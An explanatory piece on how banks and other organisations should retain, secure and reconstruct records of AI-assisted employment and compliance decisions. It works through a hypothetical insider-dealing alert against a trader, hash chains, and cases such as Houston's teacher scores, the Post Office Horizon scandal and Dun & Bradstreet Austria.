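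Three measures resolve most of the conflict. A purpose-based schedule gives each copy of a record its own reason for being kept and its own deletion date, so the bank's surveillance team may hold a chat for five years while human resources deletes its copy after one. Restricted access limits the harm while the record exists, since an old alert that only two investigators can open won't influence a promotion. A legal hold postpones the deletion of material relevant to a dispute until the dispute is over. The GDPR allows for this by letting a firm refuse to erase data it needs for legal claims.

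No deletion deadline works if staff make private copies. A bank can delete the official file on time and still have the AI summary in a manager's inbox.

### An alert that proved unfounded

Suppose the trader in London sent the message on Thursday 5 March 2026. The following Tuesday, an analyst opened the chat and found that the two friends had been arguing about crude oil all week. The trader wasn't on the list of people who knew about the profit warning, and the friend's fund had sold none of the shares through the bank. The analyst closed the alert on 12 March without reporting it to the FCA. By then the system had blocked the trader's access for two days and human resources had opened a file.

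The bank could adopt this schedule:

| Material | Who may open it | Delete in | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat | Surveillance team | March 2031 | Five-year rule on trading communications |
| Alert, score, summary, prompt, the fund's trades and the analyst's reasons | Surveillance team | March 2031 | Five-year rule on market-abuse analysis |
| File on the two-day suspension | One human resources officer | March 2027 | The trader may complain about it |
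| Test case with names and other identifying details removed | Staff who test the model | When it no longer helps with testing | Measuring false alerts |

Only the five-year periods come from financial regulation. The FCA can ask the bank to keep communications for up to seven years. The bank chose the one-year period itself and should be able to explain it.

If the trader asks the bank to erase everything, the bank can refuse to erase the records it must keep by law. But the record should state clearly that the analyst cleared the trader, and why. "Closed, no further action" might suggest to a reader in 2029 that the bank had suspected something and couldn't prove it. The cleared alert also shouldn't raise the trader's next score, although an investigator may look at it if new evidence suggests a pattern. The bank shouldn't mention the alert in a reference to another employer.

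Suppose the trader's lawyer writes to the bank in June 2026, alleging that it suspended the trader because of nationality. The bank must stop any scheduled deletion of the human resources file, the alert and the records of that model version. It must also keep the files on colleagues with similar scores whom it did not suspend, because the trader doesn't have those files and they may decide the case. If the dispute ends in May 2027, the retention period for the human resources file will have ended, and the bank can delete everything in it except what it needs to prove the settlement. The bank must still keep the surveillance records until March 2031.

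### The periods compared

The date a retention period starts can matter more than its length. A New York brokerage keeps an employee's application form until three years after the employee leaves, so a form from 2026 may still be on file in 2060, whereas a report on unusual trading from the same year may be gone by 2028. Investment advisers must keep communications for five years and brokerages for three, which complicates retention for businesses that are both. In *Communications Retention Rules*, SIFMA asks for three years for both.

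| Rule | Material | Minimum period | Starting from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 18 | Provider's technical documentation | 10 years | The system's arrival on the market |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Automatic logs | 6 months, or longer if the purpose requires it; financial institutions keep them with their regulatory records | Not stated |
| EU and UK market-abuse rules | Analysis of suspicious orders and trades | 5 years | Creation of the record |
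| EU and UK trading rules | Calls and messages about trades | 5 years, up to 7 on request | Creation of the record |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Trade lists and ledgers | 6 years | Creation of the record |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Business communications | 3 years | Creation of the record |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Reports on unusual customer activity | 18 months, or prompt reproduction | Date of the report |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Compliance and supervision manuals | 3 years | End of the manual's use |
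| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Employees' application forms | 3 years | End of employment |
| FINRA Rule 4511 | FINRA records with no other period | 6 years | Creation of the record |
| California employment rules | Automated-decision system data | 4 years | The record or the personnel action, whichever is later |
| US litigation | Relevant prompts, outputs and logs | Until the dispute ends | The point when a lawsuit is foreseeable |

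## What makes a past decision possible to reconstruct and contest?

A bank can comply with all these retention periods and still be unable to explain a decision. Suppose the analyst had clicked "confirm" in March 2026 instead of clearing the trader, and the bank had dismissed the trader on 15 May. A tribunal hears the case a year later. The chat is in the message archive, the score in the surveillance database, the analyst's note in a case-management tool and the hearing minutes in a human resources folder. The vendor has replaced the model twice. The software generated three summaries of the chat, and nobody can tell which one the disciplinary panel read, because none has a case number.

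### Records of the whole process

A decision process is reviewable if someone can later establish what happened, why, and whether it was proper. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) applies this idea from administrative law to automated decisions. An English judge reviewing a government decision asks whether the official had the power to decide, considered the right things and followed a fair procedure, and doesn't usually decide the case afresh. The judge needs a record of that procedure to answer these questions.

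The framework divides the process into four stages. In the trader's case, they would look like this:

- Commissioning is the choice to use a system at all. If the bank bought the software only to rank alerts, the trader can ask who later allowed its summaries into disciplinary hearings.
- Model building includes collecting data, training and testing. The trader can ask whether anyone tried the model on oil traders' slang.
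- Decision-making runs from deployment through daily use to the consequences. It includes the alert threshold, the summary, what the analyst did with it, and the dismissal.
- Investigation covers later audits and complaints. If three other traders have already complained about summaries that left out half a conversation, the person hearing this appeal should know.

Cobbe and colleagues consider many attempts to make AI accountable too narrow because they concentrate on explaining the model, which is only one part of a process that people design and run. A perfect explanation of the trader's score would list the words that raised it, but the tribunal still wouldn't know that a manager had lowered the threshold in February or that the analyst had forty cases to clear that day.

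The records should also capture what actually happened. For example, an access log can show that the analyst had the chat open for twelve seconds.

More records aren't always better, though, because they contain personal data, cost money to store and can make the few facts that matter harder to find. A bank that logged its analysts' every mouse movement would have put its reviewers under surveillance and probably learned little about the trader. The bank should be able to say what question it keeps each record to answer.

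### Why running the model again doesn't settle the matter

A reviewer who checks a disputed output by giving the language model the same input again may get a different answer, because these models usually choose their words partly at random. Operators can switch off this deliberate randomness by setting a value called the temperature to zero, but some variation remains.

*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers sent the same prompt to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers differed because the server processes several requests together, and the size of the group slightly changes the rounding in its calculations. Once the researchers removed that effect, all 1,000 answers were identical. Exact repetition is therefore possible, but it requires control over the computers that run the model,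 which a bank doesn't have when it rents a model from a vendor.

The vendor may also have withdrawn the model or updated it without changing its name. Many systems search for documents before they answer. By the following year, the compliance department may have rewritten the policy the system retrieved, and the friend may have deleted some messages.

Saving the original summary solves part of this problem because it shows what the analyst read, but it doesn't show whether the mistake was a rare result or a systematic fault. If the bank still has the same model and input, it can check by generating the summary 200 times. If 190 of the new summaries also state that the trader advised a friend to sell shares, the fault is systematic, and other employees' files may contain it too. If only four do, the mistake was a rare result.

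The model's own explanation is even less reliable, because it may not describe how the model reached its answer. Ozturk and Aydiner cite research in which up to 57% of a system's citations were unfaithful, meaning that the model seemed to have answered from memory and found a source afterwards. Such a source may still support the answer, so a reviewer could check it, find nothing wrong, and still not know what produced the accusation against the trader.

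Changing the input gives better evidence. The bank could remove the trader's nationality from the material and see whether the score falls. Ozturk and Aydiner similarly altered a fact in a source, and all five answers followed the altered version. Five answers is a very small sample, and both researchers work for the organisation that develops the system. Even a large test of this kind would show only what the model responds to in general, so the panel must still be able to give its own reasons for the dismissal and support them with the original messages.

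### Building a record of one decision

Standard software does little of this automatically. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes AI agents that checked the identity of applicants for a US consumer credit product. US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the specific reasons. Guda and colleagues found that no agent framework (ready-made software for building agents) produced a record of each decision that could meet this requirement without extra work.

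The finding comes from their own account of a single deployment. The lender's audit records are confidential, so outsiders can't check the finding or tell how many frameworks it covers. It is best read as a report from experienced engineers, and newer frameworks may do better. Still, the fault they describe is plausible. The agents had logged their actions well enough for programmers to fix bugs, but nothing connected a log entry to a particular applicant, so an auditor who started from a rejected application couldn't find out which documents the agents had consulted.

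A firm can build a usable record in eight steps.

1. Give the case an identifier at the start and attach it to every search, model output and human action. Guda and colleagues had to modify every tool their agents used. Their design also numbers the events in a case, so a missing event leaves a gap.
2. Record the version of the model, its settings and standing instructions, the alert threshold and the policy in force.
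3. Save a copy of everything the system retrieved. A link is not enough, because the document behind it may change.
4. Save the output exactly as it appeared on the reviewer's screen.
5. Record what the reviewer did with it. In a draft standard from the company Brightbeam AI, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose storing each human edit as a comparison of the old and new text, together with a reason. Their format also distinguishes a reviewer who declined to decide from one who never replied.
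6. Have the decision-maker sign the final version digitally. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, and it fits one exact text, so changing a comma invalidates it.
7. Enter each event in an append-only log, which lets people add entries but not change old ones.
8. Before the decision takes effect, try to reconstruct the case from its identifier alone. In the design by Guda and colleagues, a case goes to a person if anything is missing.

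Firms are most likely to skip the last step, but it lets them find missing evidence while somebody can still supply it. A year later, the analyst may have left the bank.

Even a complete record of this kind has limits. The lender's compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores, but nobody had yet approved the new policy for the agents' use, so the agents kept applying the old one. Internal auditors noticed this, not the monitoring software. A record of the policy version can help an auditor find all the affected applicants, but only once somebody knows that the version was out of date.

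The check in step 8 also assumes that every action passes through the logging software. If an engineer gives an agent a direct connection to another database, the file may look complete even though the agent's actions there are missing. A signature proves only that somebody used the manager's key to sign the text, not that the manager read it.

### How a hash chain reveals a change

An append-only log is only as trustworthy as its administrators, who in this case work for the bank. A hash chain makes their changes detectable. Each log entry has a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from the entry and the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry changes its hash and all the later ones.

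A simplified version of the chain can be calculated with pencil and paper. It starts at 0, and each new fingerprint comes from multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the number in the new entry and keeping the last two digits.

| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives the message a score of 91 | 0 × 7 + 91 = 91 | 91 |
| The analyst has the chat open for 12 seconds | 91 × 7 + 12 = 649 | 49 |
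| The disciplinary hearing lasts 40 minutes | 49 × 7 + 40 = 383 | 83 |

Before the tribunal hearing, someone at the bank changes 12 seconds to 720. The second calculation now gives 91 × 7 + 720 = 1,357, so the fingerprint should be 57, but the log still shows 49. If the person replaces the 49 with 57, the third entry no longer matches, because 57 × 7 + 40 = 439, so its fingerprint should be 39, but the log shows 83.

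A careful forger would recalculate the whole chain, producing a consistent log that ends with 39. The forgery can be detected only if someone outside the bank already has the original fingerprint, 83. The bank could send its latest fingerprint to an external auditor every evening without revealing anything about the trader. Without this step, a hash chain mainly protects against careless tampering.

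The toy formula also makes it easy to alter a record undetected, since 112 seconds would produce the same fingerprint as 12. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 64-character fingerprints. Nobody is known to have found two different texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

A hash can't show that an entry was true when somebody wrote it. If the analyst left the chat open for twelve minutes while away from the desk, the chain will still preserve the entry "720 seconds". It also can't show that a conversation went unlogged or that the analyst read a summary in another program.

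Hash chains can conflict with the duty to delete personal data, because removing an entry breaks the chain. The usual solution is to keep the chat in ordinary storage and only its fingerprint in the log. The bank can then delete the chat when the retention period ends without breaking the chain. The bank should add a random value to the text before calculating the fingerprint, and delete that value along with the chat. Otherwise, someone could guess a short entry such as "trader dismissed", calculate its fingerprint and see whether it matches.

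### Houston: a score that nobody could check

The Houston school district rated its teachers with software that estimated how much each had improved students' test results. The software company, SAS, treated its formulas and code as trade secrets. The district used the scores in decisions about dismissals without checking them, and the teachers couldn't check them either. Several teachers and their union sued.

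In May 2017, a federal judge let the teachers' procedural due process claim go to trial. As public employees, some teachers had a constitutionally protected interest in their jobs, and they had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. The judge thought errors were a realistic possibility, since anything from a typing mistake to a fault in the code could cause one. The district had also told teachers that it couldn't correct an individual score without repeating the analysis for the whole district, which would be expensive and could change everyone else's score.

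The teachers did not win on every point. The judge accepted that a public employer may rationally use even a blunt tool to measure performance, and did not order SAS to publish its code. If a public agency can't provide due process while keeping an algorithm secret, the remedy is to stop using the algorithm for such decisions, which leaves the trade secret intact. The case settled before trial, and the district agreed not to use these scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores remained unverifiable.

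The decision doesn't bind private employers, and a ruling that a claim may proceed is weaker than a final judgment. But it usefully distinguishes knowing a score from being able to check it. The teachers had their scores, but to contest them they would have needed the student data, the method and a way to repeat the calculation. A trader who receives only "insider-dealing risk 0.91" is in a similar position, and publishing the bank's model wouldn't help much if nobody had saved the messages it processed.

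### Horizon: records that everybody trusted

Nobody in Houston proved that a particular score was wrong, but in the British Post Office scandal, people lost their livelihoods and sometimes their freedom because of incorrect computer records.

From 1999, the Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, had to make up any shortfall in their accounts. When Horizon reported missing money, the Post Office suspended many of them, ended their contracts and often prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. Courts wrongly convicted hundreds of them, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*.

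In 2019, the High Court found in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. Fujitsu staff had also been able to change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. In 2024, Parliament took the highly unusual step of quashing the remaining convictions by statute.

Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 after a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers had asked repeatedly for data that an expert could use to test Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021, along with those of 38 others. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly and to disclose what it knew. Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, kept a detailed log of transactions, but in many cases the Post Office had not obtained it.

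The accused sub-postmasters therefore needed access to the logs and the list of known bugs, and somebody independent who could interpret them. Better logging alone would not have been enough. A hash chain might have exposed a secret change to an old entry, but it would also have preserved a false shortfall caused by a bug and made it look more trustworthy.

English law has made computer evidence harder to contest. Until 2000, anyone using a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had worked properly. The Ministry of Justice explains that courts have since presumed this unless there is evidence to the contrary. A defendant has to find that evidence in a system that usually belongs to the other side.

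Ministers have been considering reform for almost two years. A public consultation, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), opened in January 2025 and has closed. In February 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed restoring the old requirement (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). A revised proposal in March would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable.

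Its sponsor, Baroness Chakrabarti, withdrew it on 10 March after talks with the minister. According to Hansard, Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, had the impression that the minister wanted to address the problem through court rules. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly in force since 5 October, left the parts on expert evidence and hearsay unchanged. At the start of December 2026, the presumption apparently still applied.

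The government gives two reasons for caution. First, almost every prosecution now includes computer evidence, so having to prove that each device worked could cause long delays. Arbuthnot replied that France, Germany and India have stricter requirements and still hold trials. Second, the Ministry of Justice argues that the Horizon convictions resulted from deliberate failures to investigate and disclose, which no rule of evidence can prevent. A dishonest party can mislead a court under any rule, but under the old requirement the Post Office would have had to present evidence that Horizon worked, and the defence could have questioned whoever gave it.

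The presumption that a computer was operating correctly is stranger when applied to AI, because a language model that mistakes crude oil for shares has not malfunctioned in the usual sense. According to Hansard, Baroness Kidron, another supporter of the reform, mentioned AI hallucinations in the same debate and asked how people can challenge a system they have no access to.

The consultation considered treating ordinary digital material, such as text messages, differently from software-generated evidence. This would work well in the trader's case because, if the FCA prosecuted, the court could accept the bank's copy of the chat fairly easily but ask for proof that a score or summary was reliable before relying on it.

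### What the affected person may demand

In the EU, the clearest answer comes from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had carried out the check, how it had reached the result. Dun & Bradstreet refused to give details, citing trade secrets.

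The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions. The Court held that this includes an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to the person's data to obtain the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient. It might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

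Suppose a bank in Frankfurt automatically withholds a trader's bonus because of a misconduct score of 84, above the limit of 80. Under this ruling, a useful explanation would name the chats and trades that contributed to the score, and might add that it would have been 61 without the message of 5 March. The trader would then know which message to explain. The bank can calculate that second score only if it has kept the input and can still run the same version of the model, so the right to an explanation depends on records kept from the start.

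The Court held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, rather than decide for itself what to withhold. The authority or court then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also found that national law can't decide the outcome in advance, as an Austrian rule did by generally excluding access where it would endanger a trade secret. A bank therefore needs a contract that lets it pass the vendor's confidential information to an authority, because otherwise it may have to give an explanation that it can't provide.

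This procedure protects secrets better than publication does and gives the person more than the Houston teachers had. But the person may never see the decisive material, and must trust an authority that may have little time or technical expertise.

If a panel really decided on the dismissal, the trader has a weaker claim to such an explanation but can still ask for a copy of their personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, the score, the summary and the analyst's notes about the trader are the trader's personal data. A London bank must normally respond to such a request too, but it may withhold material if disclosure would harm the detection of crime, and it must consider the friend's privacy.

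Data-protection law gives the trader a right of access to their own personal data. That right usually doesn't cover the model's test results or the files of colleagues who kept their jobs. The trader would have to ask the employment tribunal to order disclosure of those records, and show that they are relevant.

### A complete file for the trader's case

The bank should be able to assemble the following file from the case identifier.

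| Item | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The full chat from that week, with times, edits and deletions | What did the two friends say, and what were they talking about? |
| The list of people who knew about the profit warning, as it stood on 5 March | Could the trader have passed on inside information? |
| The trades the bank could see, with a note of what it couldn't see | Did anyone appear to use the information? |
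| The alert, its score and the threshold that day | Why did the bank look at this message? |
| The model's version, settings and standing instructions | Which system produced the output, and whose cases did it also handle? |
| The prompt and a copy of everything the model received | Did the model have the discussion of crude oil? |
| The summary as it appeared on the screen | What did the analyst read? |
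| Test results for that version on similar chats | How often did the system make this kind of mistake? |
| The log of what the analyst opened, and for how long | Did the analyst look at the original messages? |
| The analyst's notes and any changes to the summary | What did the analyst conclude, and why? |
| The conduct policy in force on 5 March | Which rule did the trader allegedly break, as it read at the time? |
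| The letter setting out the allegation, and the trader's reply | What did the trader have to answer, and what was the answer? |
| The panel's signed decision, listing the evidence it considered | Who decided, on what basis, and what did they make of the reply? |
| The appeal decision and the name of the person who made it | Did somebody new examine the case? |
| The fingerprints held by the external auditor | Has anyone changed the file since? |
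| A list of deleted or withheld items, with reasons | What is missing? |

Any suspicion report must stay out of the trader's copy because of the ban on tipping off, so it needs a separate file and log. Even a gap in the numbering could reveal that a report exists, since a trader who sees entries 11 and 13 will wonder about entry 12.

With this file, the trader can make a precise complaint. Suppose the copy of the input shows that the search passed only nine of the week's 140 messages to the model, and that none of the nine mentions oil. The access log shows that the analyst had the chat open for twelve seconds, and the panel's decision lists the summary as its only evidence of what the trader meant. The trader can then show where the mistake arose and that two later reviews failed to catch it. Such a file would also help the bank if its decision had been right. It would show a tribunal that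 the trader's name was on the list, that the analyst had spent forty minutes in the chat, and that the panel had considered the explanation about oil and given reasons for rejecting it.

A bank can test a case file before any dispute by asking an employee unfamiliar with the case to explain from the file what happened. If the employee has to ask the analyst, the file is incomplete.
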